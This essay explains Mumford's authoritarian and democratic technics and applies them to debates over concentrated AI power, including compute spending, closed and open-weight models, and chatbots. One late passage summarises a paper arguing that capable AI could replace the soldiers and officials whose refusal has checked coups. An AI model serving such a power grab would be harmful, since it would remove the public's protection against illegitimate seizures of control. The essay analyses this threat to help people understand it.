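# Lewis Mumford's authoritarian and democratic technics in debates about AI power

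## The two kinds of technology in Mumford's 1964 essay

In an eight-page essay published in 1964, the American writer Lewis Mumford distinguished two kinds of technology, which he called authoritarian and democratic technics. The authoritarian kind is large and centrally directed, and it uses people as its parts. The democratic kind is small and directed by the people who work with it. Mumford thought that both had existed since antiquity and that the authoritarian kind was close to wiping out the democratic kind. People now raise a similar worry about artificial intelligence when they argue over whether a few companies and governments will control the most capable systems, and whether anyone should be able to download and run them. A few of these people cite Mumford, but many more reason along similar lines without citing him.

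Mumford (1895–1990) grew up in New York and never earned a university degree. He left City College after being diagnosed with tuberculosis, as Eugene Halton recounts in *A Brief Biography of Lewis Mumford (1895-1990)*. He preferred to call himself a writer rather than a historian or a philosopher. For more than thirty years he was the architecture critic of *The New Yorker*. His books include *Technics and Civilization* (1934) and *The City in History* (1961), which won the National Book Award. He was criticising nuclear weapons by 1946, and he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom in 1964, the year he published the essay.

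Mumford's *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (1964) appeared in the journal *Technology and Culture*, volume 5, number 1, pages 1 to 8. It probably began as a speech at a two-day meeting for the tenth anniversary of the Fund for the Republic. Jacobs (1964), in a review of the volume *Challenges to Democracy*, lists Mumford among the meeting's main speakers and gives his subject as democracy and technology, but does not give the title of his address.

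"Technics" is Mumford's word for tools and machines together with the skills, habits and organisation that go with them. He preferred it to "technology" because it includes the human and social side of invention, according to WNYC's *The Decline of American Cities*. In the essay he uses both words without strictly distinguishing them.

### Democracy and the two definitions

Mumford begins with a definition of democracy on which the rest of his argument depends. He writes that democracy puts what all people have in common above whatever any organisation, institution or group claims for itself. It gives "final authority to the whole, rather than the part", and only living human beings, alone or together, can express that whole, so a ministry, company or machine cannot. Experts and institutions still have a useful role, but only by democratic permission. Mumford groups several practices around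 this principle and notes that societies have had them in varying amounts: communal self-government, free communication between equals, open access to the common store of knowledge, protection from arbitrary outside control, and a sense of personal responsibility for acts that affect everyone.

Mumford's idea of democracy is closer to self-direction in daily life, and his list of its features does not include elections. He accepts that a sick person hands some autonomy over to others, but he thinks someone who did so every day, in everything, would be living as a permanent invalid.

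Mumford admits that democracy in this sense is most visible in small groups whose members know each other, and that large numbers of people also need a more abstract form of association. He argues that it is much easier to destroy democracy by placing all authority at the top of a hierarchy than to build democratic practice into a centrally directed organisation, because such an organisation runs most efficiently when the people in it have no purposes of their own. He moves from politics to technology on this basis, since if efficiency in large systems depends on such people, choosing a way of producing things also means choosing who will have authority.

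Mumford claims that two technologies have repeatedly existed side by side since late Neolithic times in the Near East. The authoritarian one centres on the system and has enormous power, but it is unstable by nature. The democratic one centres on people and has much less power, but it adapts well and lasts. He concedes that the claim is controversial and rests on interpretations nobody had yet properly criticised.

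Mumford defines democratic technics as small-scale production that rests mainly on human skill and animal energy and stays, "even when employing machines", under the active direction of the craftsman or the farmer. Each group develops its own gifts and makes discreet use of what nature supplies. Such production could not achieve anything very grand, but Mumford argues that it lasted because it was widespread and demanded little, which let it adapt and recover where something bigger would have collapsed.

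Mumford explains authoritarian technics through its history rather than defining it in a single sentence. A reader has to infer the definition from that history: large-scale technology under central direction, which serves the system's purposes and treats people as parts of that system.

### Machines made of people

That history starts around the fourth millennium BC, when kings combined technical invention, scientific observation and central political control. Work that villages had done separately, at their own pace, now came under one ruler, who could set thousands of people to a task no village would have thought of. The rulers had writing, mathematics, astronomy and irrigation to help them. Mumford argues that because they had little metal but did have captives from their wars, they built their machines out of human beings and did not bother to invent mechanical substitutes.

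Mumford means "machine" fairly literally. Its human parts were specialised, standardised, replaceable and dependent on one another. He names three such machines: the work army, the military army and the bureaucracy. *Technics and (para)praxis* (Swer, 2004), a study of Mumford's debt to Freud, gives the workforce that built the pyramids as the standard example. A ruler could use such a body of people to apply great force at a distance, provided they all behaved uniformly. Mumford credits these machines with construction and destruction on an unprecedented scale. He also credits them with the first controlled abundance, with harvests large enough to feed cities and free a trained minority for religion, science, administration or war. He thinks this abundance is why people at home put up with a system that rested on forced labour and slavery.

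The weaknesses Mumford lists in the system can be divided into two kinds. Some limited its reach. Villages resisted absorption, and even Rome, once it had broken resistance and collected its taxes, left them a good deal of local autonomy. As long as farming took up some 90 per cent of all labour, mass organisation stayed mostly in the cities. The other weaknesses made the system liable to break. The great human machines had no inner coherence, so one interrupted message or missing link in the chain of command could make them fall apart. They also depended on the myth of divine kingship, which Mumford regards as paranoid, with its suspicions and its claim to unconditional obedience. Swer attributes the instability to a single cause, the need for total cooperation from every individual.

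Mumford covers several thousand years in about a page and cites no excavation or text, so it is unclear how far his account can be trusted as history. Swer argues that Mumford never meant his historical writing as history proper, and that it works more like psychoanalysis, diagnosing a society through its past. That may well have been his intention, but his thesis still depends on the history being roughly right. Without the ancient human machines, the modern case is the only example of authoritarian technics, and there is no recurring pattern.

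### Where the line runs

Mumford dates authoritarian technics back more than five thousand years, so his distinction is not between old tools and new machines. Authoritarian technics lapsed for long periods in many parts of the world and came back with the factory, the drilled army and modern science. He calls the inventors of nuclear bombs, space rockets and computers the pyramid builders of his own time.

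For Swer, the difference between the two kinds of technology lies in the social relations they set up and has little to do with how complex they are. A royal bureaucracy was complicated even when it had hardly any equipment, and a craftsman may use machines and still be practising democratic technics.

The two kinds of technology also don't correspond to forms of government. Potters and weavers kept some freedom at work under despots who taxed them heavily. Mumford argues that Western nations were restoring absolute rule in their factories at the same time as they overthrew absolute kings. In his account, modern authoritarian technology needs no king because authority lies in the system itself, which has trapped its own managers and scientists along with everyone else. He later used the term "megamachine" for a society organised this way, as one machine with human components.

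Mumford's examples make the distinction clearer than his definitions do. The textile trade of Damascus and the pottery trade of fifth-century Athens used machines, the loom and the potter's wheel, but they are easy to classify as democratic. The ruler took tribute, while the people in the workshop decided how the cloth or the pot would look. The same loom in a factory, where an overseer sets the pattern and the pace, would be authoritarian by Mumford's definition.

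He puts more weight on John Glenn, the astronaut who orbited the Earth three times in February 1962, and he seems to have got parts of the story wrong. Mumford says that automatic controls operated from a remote centre malfunctioned, that Glenn barely saved his own life by stepping in, and that he climbed out of the capsule with the words "Now let man take over!" *Mercury Mission Accomplished*, a chapter of NASA's history of the programme, gives a different account. During the first orbit a small thruster on the capsule stopped responding and the craft began to drift to the right. Glenn switched to manual control and brought it back. After about twenty minutes the thruster recovered, but then the opposite one failed, and he had to pilot the craft full-time from then on. The fault lay in the capsule, not in a remote control centre. During the descent the craft swung so violently that he could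 not steady it manually, and he switched on an auxiliary damping system. The parachute that finally steadied it opened automatically, just as he was reaching for the switch. The chapter gives Glenn's first words on leaving the capsule as "It was hot in there," and Mumford names no source for the line he quotes.

Mumford does not mention that Glenn could take over only because the capsule had a hand controller. *The Friendship 7 Hand Controller*, from Ohio State University Libraries, says that engineers had first planned a capsule that would fly on automatic control alone, and that the controller was there because the astronauts asked for it. Glenn had also trained to take over, working through some 189 simulated failures on the ground. The space programme was still not democratic, since NASA owned the rocket and the tracking stations and had set the purpose of the flight. Mumford himself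 calls Glenn a willing agent of authoritarian technics. Glenn's case shows that a person can have real control at one point in a system without any say over what the system is for.

The car is harder to classify because it is small and steered by its driver, like a craftsman's tool, yet Mumford complains that a glut of cars is destroying cities. His remedy is to redesign cities for the walker, whom he calls a more efficient human agent. He gives the matter one sentence, so any account of his reasoning is partly guesswork. Presumably, once a city has spread out to suit cars, residents who would rather walk can no longer reach work or the shops, so they need to own a car. Being able to steer it themselves does not remove that need. Mumford is judging the whole arrangement of roads, distances and vehicles rather than the car alone.

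His last case is childbirth. He welcomes a shift away from a procedure "centered in hospital routine", which he calls authoritarian and often lethal, towards one that gives the initiative back to the mother and the rhythms of her body. He offers no figures for "lethal", and hospitals also save mothers and babies who would have died at home. This weakens his rhetoric more than his point, since he wants to keep the genuine advantages of scientific technics and his complaint is about who decides what happens and when. A woman in a well-equipped hospital who can turn down a procedure has the initiative he is asking for. The example is less helpful for cases where handing over control is safer, as when a patient is under anaesthetic. The most Mumford offers here is his remark that people who are ill may surrender some autonomy, so long as this does not become their whole way of living.

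### Five questions

Mumford gave no test for telling the two kinds of technology apart, so the following questions are inferred from his definitions and examples.

1. **How large and how widely spread is the technology?** Democratic technics is small and turns up in every village. Authoritarian technics gathers resources and people under one direction.
2. **Who directs it at the point of use?** This is what separates the weaver in a workshop from the weaver in a factory, and it is what Glenn gained when he took the hand controller.
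3. **Whose purposes does it serve?** Mumford wants people to ask what is good for human beings, and not what is good for General Motors, IBM or the Pentagon. He liked the slogan of the do-it-yourself movement, for instance, but thought the movement had got stuck in an attempt to sell still more machines.
4. **Can users refuse it, alter it or leave?** A city built for cars does badly here. So does the bargain Mumford calls the magnificent bribe, in which people receive abundant goods and give up control over what is on offer and how they live.
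5. **Does it survive the failure of its centre?** Villages could carry on without a king. A work army could not.

Direction, purpose and the freedom to refuse all come from a phrase near the end of the essay, where Mumford says that people must cut the system back until it permits "human alternatives, human interventions, and human destinations". Scale and survival come from his thesis, which contrasts a powerful but unstable kind of technology with a weaker one that lasts.

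The answers will not always agree, as the car shows, and Mumford gives no rule for weighing them. His definition of democratic technics includes the words "small scale," yet he also says that the democratic process can redeem large areas of modern technology. He proposes to do this by putting the human personality back in at every stage, which sounds like a plan for big systems as well as small ones. On that reading, direction and purpose matter more than size, though a reader who takes the definition literally could fairly disagree.

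The ancient machines were fragile partly because their human parts could disobey. Mumford considers this their most serious weakness and believes that automation has removed it. He does not discuss whether automation also removes the danger of a broken chain of command, though a system of perfectly obedient machines might still stop when its centre does.

With AI, much depends on who holds a model and who can change it, and the field has terms for these differences. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it behaves. A closed model's weights stay with the developer, so other people can use the model only through the developer's service or a licensed host. An open-weight model is one whose weights others can download, run and modify, though the developer often doesn't release the training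 data or code. Developers release open-source AI with the weights, the code and enough information about the training data for others to study and rebuild it.

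## Mumford's argument and the main objections to it

Mumford concludes that authoritarian technics may soon wipe out what is left of democratic technics. He bases this on four claims about the modern world, some much better supported than others.

Mumford begins with nineteenth-century thinkers such as Auguste Comte and Herbert Spencer, who expected science and invention to produce a peaceful, democratic society. He replies that political democracy mattered less and less even as it spread, because absolute rule had come back in the factory and science later gave it command over enormous amounts of energy. He concedes that strong democratic reactions in many places left the outcome in doubt for two centuries, but he doesn't name them. Trade unions and factory laws would be obvious examples, and they count against his argument because they show workers and voters changing how factories ran.

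Mumford next claims that automation has freed rulers from their old dependence on people who could disobey. Two years later, in *The First Megamachine*, he weakened this claim by remarking that automated factories only conceal the people still essential to them. If those people can strike or quit, automation has reduced rulers' dependence on them without ending it.

Mumford also claims that nobody visible gives the orders any more. Rebels in an ancient kingdom knew whom to overthrow, but he compares the modern system to a god whom people cannot confront, let alone defy. As he words it, this is the least convincing of the four claims, because companies and ministries have identifiable heads. He may mean that replacing them changes little, since he thinks everyone who serves the system feels the same compulsion to extend its control.

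People in democracies could vote against such a system or refuse what it makes, but mostly they don't. Mumford argues that this is because they have accepted the magnificent bribe. If they go on accepting it, he expects the remaining democratic technics to disappear and any surviving autonomy to have no real effect, like voting in a totalitarian state for leaders who are already in place.

Mumford adds two caveats. He says the danger comes from an outlook, not from any particular discovery or electronic invention. This outlook, which he traces to Francis Bacon and Galileo, makes control over nature, and eventually over people, the chief purpose of life. He also says he is warning about what may happen, not predicting it. Elsewhere he is much less careful. He writes that authoritarian technics already has "absolute command" of cosmic energies and that people who accept the bribe have no further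 choice. If both claims were literally true, a warning would be pointless. The argument works better if they describe strong tendencies.

### The terms of the bribe

Mumford thinks the modern system controls people more firmly than the openly brutal systems of the past because it accepts the democratic principle that every member of society should share in its goods. Each person may claim food, housing, fast transport, instant communication, medical care, entertainment and education in quantities that even a privileged minority could hardly get before.

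The bargain has two conditions. People must not ask for anything the system doesn't provide, and they must take everything it does provide, in the quantities that suit the system rather than the person. The first condition would apply in a town that offered its residents forty models of car but no way to walk to work. By the second, Mumford probably means an economy that depends on ever-rising consumption, where people who buy little seem to be misbehaving, since nobody literally has to buy everything in the shops. He wrote in 1970 that "continence and selectivity" would be the unforgivable sins of such a society, as the historian Zachary Loeb notes in *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail*.

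In *The Magnificent Bribe* (Real Life, 2021), Loeb returns to the subject and stresses that Mumford was describing a deal rather than a gift. People hand over authority, which was the core of Mumford's own definition of democracy. That definition did not mention a share in goods, yet Mumford also calls such a share democracy's basic principle. He partly repairs the inconsistency by also calling the share one part of the democratic promise, and he complains that people have received this part and stopped asking for the rest.

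Mumford himself raises the obvious objection that the goods are real, so accepting them might be a fair bargain. He agrees that they are real but replies that the bargain is dangerous, because a system so far out of human control may poison people while feeding them or exterminate them while defending them. He then asks whether it is worth giving up a few years at Walden Pond, where Henry David Thoreau lived in a cabin, for a lifetime in Walden Two, the community run on behavioural psychology in B. F. Skinner's novel of the same name. The comparison will only persuade readers who would have liked Thoreau's way of life.

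Mumford has a better reply in his remark that no further choice remains once people opt for the system. People can genuinely consent to a system and still give up more than they agreed to. Someone who buys a car, for example, hasn't agreed to lose the bus service, which may close once enough of their neighbours have bought cars too.

Mumford's argument did not require him to reject the devices themselves. He rode in cars, flew and talked to friends on the telephone, and in 1970 he wrote that people should not dismiss refrigerators, washing machines or computers out of hand. Real Life quotes his advice to examine the losses that come with such devices and ask whether the benefits justify those losses, including in the long term.

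### Cutting the system back

Mumford's remedy is to cut the system back until it leaves room for human choices. He hopes this will spare people anything as drastic as the events of Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, where a society destroys its machines. He wants people to give up some quantity for real choice, to move authority from large organisations to individuals and self-governing groups, and to set limits on expansion for its own sake. They could use the leisure that machines have given them for skilled work that mass production cannot do or cannot do at a profit.

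Mumford is proposing a threshold, which a large system could pass if people were able to go around it, step in when it goes wrong and use it for their own ends. But he does not say who would cut systems back to that point, and he names no law, institution or movement. His own premises make this a serious gap. If nobody visible is in charge, there is nobody to pressure for change, and if most people like the goods the system provides, few will vote for fewer of them. He admits that the subject is too big for the end of an essay.

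According to Loeb, Mumford's later answer was that the system drew its power from a myth that it was irresistible and, for those who did not oppose it, ultimately beneficial. People who stopped believing the myth could challenge the system. This is a plausible account of how resistance starts, but these people would still need electricity, and Mumford's answer does not explain how a city could organise the supply.

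### The megamachine and the Central Computer

Mumford developed the argument in the two volumes of *The Myth of the Machine* (1967 and 1970). As Loeb points out, he moved away from the terms "authoritarian" and "democratic" technics and wrote instead about the megamachine.

*The First Megamachine* uses the engineer Franz Reuleaux's definition of a machine as a combination of resistant parts, each with a specialised function, that works under human control to transmit motion and perform work. Mumford argues that the workforce that built the Great Pyramid fits this definition, and he estimates that its hundred thousand men supplied roughly 10,000 horsepower. The machine also needed priests to organise knowledge and officials to pass orders down unchanged. In his account, the priests had to keep their knowledge secret because people would have noticed the mistakes if everyone had access to it.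 Mumford writes that such a machine could only do huge jobs, since no bureaucracy could govern a thousand little workshops, each with its own traditions and pride.

Mumford (1970), in *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. II)*, argues that the modern megamachine is also a product of war and that a constant threat of war is the surest way to hold it together. He says that rewards, or what look like rewards, have partly replaced open coercion, but conscription and fear of an enemy also keep people in line. By 1970, then, the bribe was only one of his explanations for obedience.

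In the same book, Mumford gave the invisible authority of the 1964 essay a concrete form, "the Central Computer", which, as Loeb recounts, now took the place of the divine king. It would record and process every action and conversation, and possibly in time every thought. Mumford expected this to destroy autonomy as well as privacy. A ruler with such a computer could presumably supervise the thousand workshops that the Egyptian officials could not.

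Mumford considered computers closed systems that could follow programs but not invent them, and he cited a computer failure during the Apollo 11 moon landing as evidence that people overrated them. Computers now write programs, so that judgement has dated. His practical advice that people should scrutinise the programming and keep the final decision for themselves has lasted better.

Mumford is less clear about whether the computer or its owners would rule. The Central Computer passage makes the machine itself king, but in a letter to the town planner Frederic Osborn, he wrote that people's lives would be "in the hands of those who control the system". If a few people control the system, others can regulate them, replace them or share control, but this would help little if the system has the same effects whoever owns it. Loeb reads Mumford as forecasting that computers would strengthen those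 who already had power, which would give opponents particular people to oppose.

### From bribe to blackmail

Loeb argued in 2018 that the bribe had worked so well that what he called megatechnic blackmail had taken over much of its role. Under the bribe, people take up a new device or service because it looks attractive. They keep using it under blackmail, even once they know its faults, because they would lose too much by leaving. Loeb writes that in a society where everyone uses Facebook, a person has little to gain by joining but a lot to lose by leaving.

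He draws his evidence from other writers on digital media. José van Dijck wrote that opting out of social media was hardly an option, because the norm was stronger than the law. Laura Portwood-Stacer, who studied people who abstained from Facebook, described abstention as a privilege. Young people told Sherry Turkle that smartphones and social media had brought a fear of missing out into their friendships. These observations make it plausible that refusal carries a penalty, but they don't measure how large the penalty is or who bears it.

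"Blackmail" also suggests that somebody is making threats. In most of Loeb's examples, people who leave are worse off because everyone else has joined, and no company has to threaten them. Mumford had already expressed part of the idea when he wrote that no choice would remain and, in 1970, that people would treat independence from the system as a form of sabotage. Loeb adds an order of events, in which the attraction comes first and the penalty later. His 2021 essay for Real Life describes the same process as luxuries turning into necessities.

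Loeb goes further and argues that choosing between competing services is still a choice inside the megamachine, and that an activist's smartphone deepens people's immersion in it just as a president's does. It is hard to see what evidence could count against this. If every use of a computer strengthens the system, we can no longer use the argument to distinguish a computer network that its users govern from one that they don't.

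### Requiring authority and merely suiting it

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner offers a way to make such distinctions. He quotes Mumford's thesis as a classic statement of the view that technologies have political qualities, then separates several claims that this view tends to conflate.

A design can settle a dispute. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II spent an estimated $500,000 on moulding machines for his reaper factory in Chicago. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and he abandoned them after three years, but by then he had used them to replace the skilled workers who had organised the union. A design can also favour one side without anyone intending it to. The mechanical tomato harvester, developed by researchers at the University of California, cut costs by five to seven dollars a ton, but it was priced at more than $50,000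 and made sense only for big growers. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and an estimated 32,000 jobs had been lost by the end of the 1970s. In both cases other designs or arrangements were possible.

Winner then turns to technologies that might not allow such flexibility. He distinguishes a strong claim, that a technology requires a particular form of authority, from a weaker one, that it is only strongly compatible with that form. He also asks whether the authority is needed inside the technical system or in the society around it. He accepts the strong claim for the atom bomb, which needs a rigid chain of command under any government, although a democracy can try to stop that form of authority from spreading.

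Winner's example of authority spreading outwards is nuclear power. If power companies used plutonium as fuel, governments would have to stop terrorists and criminals from stealing it, and might put workers and ordinary citizens under surveillance to do so. Winner admits that nothing is "required" in an absolute sense, but he argues that once the plants exist, people find it very hard to oppose whatever measures seem necessary for running them safely. France has since run reactors and recycled plutonium for decades and is still a democracy. So the strong claim looks wrong for society as a whole, though the French case doesn't show that civil liberties were unharmed.

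Supporters of solar power usually make the weak claim, that it suits democracy without guaranteeing it, because solar equipment works well in small, scattered units that local people can understand and manage. Winner is cautious even about this and says the results will depend on the hardware and the institutions people build around it. For example, a utility company can put thousands of panels in a desert and run them as centrally as a coal plant.

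Winner discusses Mumford alongside the stronger view that adopting a technology unavoidably brings a certain kind of politics with it. Mumford's rhetoric often supports that reading, but his argument needs only the weaker claim that large centralised systems strongly favour central authority and that the bribe wears away the alternatives. His hope of redeeming large areas of technology would be pointless if every large system required authoritarian rule. A strong tendency is enough to justify a warning, which is all he says he is giving.

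Winner also points out that people have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology. After that, money, equipment and habit fix the choice in place. This makes Mumford's remedy harder to carry out, because he proposes to cut back a system already built.

### Slaves in the workshop

Mumford writes that no slave-driver's whip left its mark on the pottery of fifth-century Athens. He mentions slavery only on the authoritarian side of his history, which makes the small workshop look freer than it was. The historian Sara Forsdyke, in *Slaves and Slavery in Ancient Greece*, finds that slaves made a significant direct contribution to Greek crafts, including vase painting. She begins with a letter from the fourth century BC in which Lesis, who was working in a foundry, wrote that he was dying from being whipped. Some scholars doubt that he was a slave, though Forsdyke thinks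 he was. She also reproduces a fifth-century vase from Locris that shows a figure tied up with ropes in a pottery workshop. Neither example concerns an Athenian potter, but together they make it hard to assume that small Greek workshops were free of such violence.

The scale of the Athenian pottery trade is another difficulty for Mumford. In *From Counting Pots to Counting People*, the archaeologist Vladimir Stissi estimates very roughly that Athens produced one to two million figured pots a year between 550 and 400 BC. Pictures of workshops show older supervisors, and boys who turned the wheels but did not direct the work. Stissi suggests that workshops had more division of labour and more short-term staff than scholars have often thought.

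Mumford's defenders can fairly reply that he claimed only "some degree" of autonomy for the workshop. The workshops were numerous and fairly small, and the state did not decide what they painted. In one that Stissi discusses, scholars can distinguish the work of between five and eight painters. Forsdyke also shows that slaves were more than instruments, since some worked apart from their masters and kept part of what they earned, and owners often had to rely on their slaves' judgement.

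This reply defends the independence of the workshop but not the freedom of everyone in it. A thousand workshops were hard for the king to govern, which protected them from him but did not help a slave whose master was in the same room. Lesis could only ask his mother and another man, Xenocles, to persuade his owners to find him a different place. Mumford's distinction therefore needs to cover more than scale, because whether a technology is democratic also depends on who gives the orders inside the group and whether the others can refuse them.

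### The case of the water supply

Large systems can also make people freer. A public water supply is large and centrally run, and few city residents could do without it, but it saves them from carrying water and from many diseases. That leaves them more time and strength to do what they want. Winner notes that enthusiasts have long made this kind of case for big technology. David Lilienthal, for example, saw a democratic promise in the electricity and fertiliser that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency, brought to rural Americans in the 1940s.

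Mumford has a good answer to part of this. He calls many of the system's products admirable and says that a self-regulating economy would make good use of them. He can also point to the terms attached to the bribe. A water supply is hardly a bribe, because the water company does not need its customers to want more water every year and has no say in how they use it.

But this answer means that size and central control are not enough to make a technology authoritarian, despite what Mumford's definitions suggest. Dependence is not enough either. Living without mains water in a city is harder than leaving Facebook, yet few people would call the water supply blackmail. The difference must lie partly in what the supplier can do with people's dependence. Residents have a say in a water system they cannot leave if they can vote out the officials who run it, see the test results and challenge the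 charges. A private owner of the same system who can cut off a district or change the terms at will has power over everyone who relies on it.

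## The distinction in arguments about concentrated AI power

Few writers apply Mumford's distinction directly to AI, but *Autonomy or Empire* does. This anonymous essay from the Cosmos Institute, which funds and trains AI developers, judges a technology by its effect on autonomy, meaning people's practised ability to work out how to live and to act on their own judgement among others who do the same.

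Cosmos Institute compares AI to the railway. Villages that had kept time by the sun or the church bell had to adopt the station clock, and towns and markets had to fit the timetable. But railways also took farmers' goods to new markets and let migrants move inland. In nineteenth-century Russia, the state laid its lines outwards from St Petersburg and Moscow, on routes that let it move troops quickly and hold the provinces. In the United States, private companies built westwards with subsidies and land grants. Cosmos Institute concludes that most inventions could be authoritarian or democratic, depending on the institutions, rules and habits around them.

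The American half of the comparison is poor evidence that the people who use large systems can direct them. By the essay's own account, the railway companies fixed freight rates, lobbied legislatures and decided whether whole regions prospered. A farmer could choose where to send his wheat but had no say in what the railway charged him. The comparison does show that large systems can be controlled by different groups.

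Cosmos Institute argues that AI has both authoritarian and democratic features. It considers the cost of training authoritarian, because the most capable models need computing clusters that cost billions of dollars, so a handful of companies and states set the direction of the field. It says the same of the deference that AI encourages, as when diners go only to the highest-rated restaurants, employers let software decide whom to interview, and followers of a meme choose to "live by the Claude and die by the Claude", a reference to Anthropic's chatbot. It considers cheap adaptation and wide access democratic, because universities, start-ups and hobbyists can adjust a trained model to local data or use it to make a smaller one, and $20 a month buys thousands of queries to one of the best models.

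The examples of deference mix two different situations. A diner can ignore the ratings, but a job applicant whom the software rejects has no such choice, because the employer deferred to it. Only the applicant is under someone else's direction in Mumford's sense. Wide access is also weak evidence of democracy, and the essay itself warns about technology "used by the many but governed by a few". *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024), which cites Mumford only in a footnote, mentions other critics who accuse the technology industry of confusing mass distribution with democratisation. Cheap adaptation is better evidence, because people who can alter a model can direct it to some extent, though they usually need the weights to alter it much.

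### Scribes and megamachines

Brosnahan (2025), in *Totalitarian Technics*, applies Mumford to AI scribes, programs that record and summarise conversations between doctors and patients. "Totalitarian" is his word for what Mumford's 1964 essay called authoritarian. The paper is a conceptual analysis with no data of its own. It combines Mumford with Iain McGilchrist, who holds that the brain's left hemisphere attends to the world narrowly, as parts to be handled, while the right takes in the whole. Brosnahan argues that technology embodies the left hemisphere's kind of attention and so tends by nature towards control. A scribe captures the words of a consultation but misses the tone, gestures and silences. He fears that doctors will become operators of an information system, and that the bureaucracy that made them short of time will use up the time they save.

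Some of the figures he cites count against his view. They come from a report by Tierney and colleagues on one year and more than 2.5 million uses of scribes, which saved doctors some 15,700 hours compared with doctors who didn't use them. In the report, 84 per cent of doctors and 56 per cent of patients described good experiences, and almost 40 per cent of patients said their doctor spent more time than usual talking to them. Brosnahan grants that scribes have democratic potential, but objects that measures such as time saved already reflect the values of a system focused on efficiency. That objection hardly applies to patients' reports that their doctor talked to them more. Researchers could test his prediction about the saved time by checking whether appointments become longer or only more numerous. The saving is still small, at about 23 seconds per use.

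In *Atlas of AI*, Kate Crawford (2021), who studies the material and human costs of AI, uses Mumford's idea of the megamachine but not his 1964 distinction. She explains that his defining modern example was the Manhattan Project, in which 130,000 people worked in secrecy on the atomic bomb. She calls AI another kind of megamachine because it depends on mines, factories, data centres and workers around the world whom its users never see. The workers she saw at an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey come close to what Mumford meant by human components. They worked ten-hour shifts, with fifteen minutes allowed off task, picking out the oddly shaped goods that robots couldn't handle.

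Her comparison is weaker on central control, because nobody directs the whole chain from a lithium mine in Nevada to a chatbot the way the army directed the Manhattan Project. Mumford could reply that authority now lies in the system itself, but that was the least convincing part of his 1964 argument.

Janata Weekly's *The Fetishism of AI* reprints a 2026 article that John Bellamy Foster wrote for the socialist magazine Monthly Review. Foster discusses Crawford at length but names Mumford only once, in a list of ten thinkers she draws on. He is much more interested in what she takes from Marx, and he concludes that society can control AI only by moving towards socialism. The article gives little reason to count him among Mumford's followers.

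### A similar conclusion from Winner

Neff (2025), in *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, reaches a conclusion close to Mumford's without citing him. She starts from Winner, and admits that historians largely discount one of his best-known stories, in which the planner Robert Moses built low bridges on Long Island to keep Black New Yorkers away from a beach. She thinks the general claim survives without the story, and she gives four premises for calling today's AI anti-democratic:

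1. AI is a set of powerful technologies of centralisation and control. Two American companies control 55 per cent of the world's cloud computing capacity, for example, and British police use live facial recognition on people in London's streets.
2. The futures that people imagine for AI feed an ideology of growth, so that anyone who calls for regulation looks like an enemy of the economy.
3. AI's promoters put efficiency before accountability.
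4. AI combines absolute control with unchecked power. Companies plan data centres, electricity supplies and undersea cables largely out of public view.

The premises about growth and efficiency describe what governments and companies care about, which could change while the technology stayed the same. The premise about centralisation has the best evidence. "Absolute control" is an overstatement, since even two companies that dominate a market have to compete with each other. Neff doesn't need the phrase, because she concludes that the outcome depends on people's choices. That fits Winner's weaker claim that a technology can favour a form of authority without requiring it.

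Her idea of democracy also differs from Mumford's. She wants decisions to be transparent and accountable to the public, and people to have a voice at work. A huge AI system could meet that standard if it were accountable to the people it affects, but Mumford would also have wanted to scale it back.

### Scale and spending

Mumford said that modern authoritarian technics commands enormous amounts of energy and gathers resources under central direction. AI spending fits his point about resources. Combined capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta rose from $150 billion in 2022 to $360 billion in 2025, and they planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg figures that Foster cites. Twenty-one other large American companies, including the biggest carmakers, railways and defence contractors, expected to spend a combined $180 billion in 2026.

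Foster cites projections that by 2030 AI will need as much electricity as countries such as Japan and India, or up to a quarter of what the United States uses. More efficient chips and models could reduce that demand, but he reports that Crawford expects the savings to be used for more computing, just as more efficient use of coal in the nineteenth century led people to burn more of it.

Companies may be able to build a good model without spending this much. Foster describes DeepSeek, a Chinese model, as more energy-efficient and cost-effective than American chatbots, though he gives no figures.

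If better methods can replace some of the spending, the barrier to entry is partly knowledge. Copying a method costs less than building a data centre, so outsiders could catch up once they learned the methods. But companies can keep their methods secret, as the priests in Mumford's account of Egypt did, and the experiments that produce new methods require a great deal of compute.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that the belief in ever bigger models benefits the companies that own most of the compute and data. Better methods could narrow their advantage without removing it, because the same companies can afford the most experiments. Central direction is the part of Mumford's description that fits them least well, because they compete with each other and their customers, unlike the pharaoh's subjects,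 can switch to a rival.

### Workers who can refuse

Mumford believed that automation had freed rulers from depending on people who could disobey. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes a parallel argument about AI. People who seize power have needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and others who could refuse. Sufficiently capable AI could do these people's work and so remove that check. Mumford wrote as though this had already happened by 1964, while the paper describes what advanced AI could make possible.

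AI companies have needed many workers, but that hasn't given most of those workers much power. Foster recounts that in 2022 OpenAI relied on people in Kenya who earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and sexual material. A company has little to fear from one worker's refusal if it can easily replace that worker.

Engineers have been harder to replace. More than three thousand Google employees signed a letter against the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to search drone footage. Google later let the contract lapse, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other suppliers. Such protests will probably have less influence as AI takes over more of the engineers' work. Developers could restore some of this check on power by training models to refuse unlawful orders, but everyone else would then have to trust the developers.

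### Chatbots and the bribe

Chatbots resemble the magnificent bribe but meet its terms only in part. They are cheap, useful and plentiful, and their users have little say in how companies train them. Subscribers to a closed model can't get much that the company doesn't offer, since they can't rebuild the model or keep an old version after the company withdraws it. But they don't have to take everything it offers. Someone who never uses a chatbot misses out on its help and can otherwise live much as before.

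Companies have reason to want more dependence than that. According to an article in New Left Review, they are keeping prices artificially low to lock customers in. The article cites JP Morgan's estimate that AI providers would need about $650 billion in annual revenue to earn a 10 per cent return, equivalent to $35 a month from each of 1.5 billion iPhone users. If prices rose steeply once people couldn't manage without the services, the bargain would start to resemble what Loeb called blackmail. For now, someone unhappy with one chatbot can usually take the same question to another.

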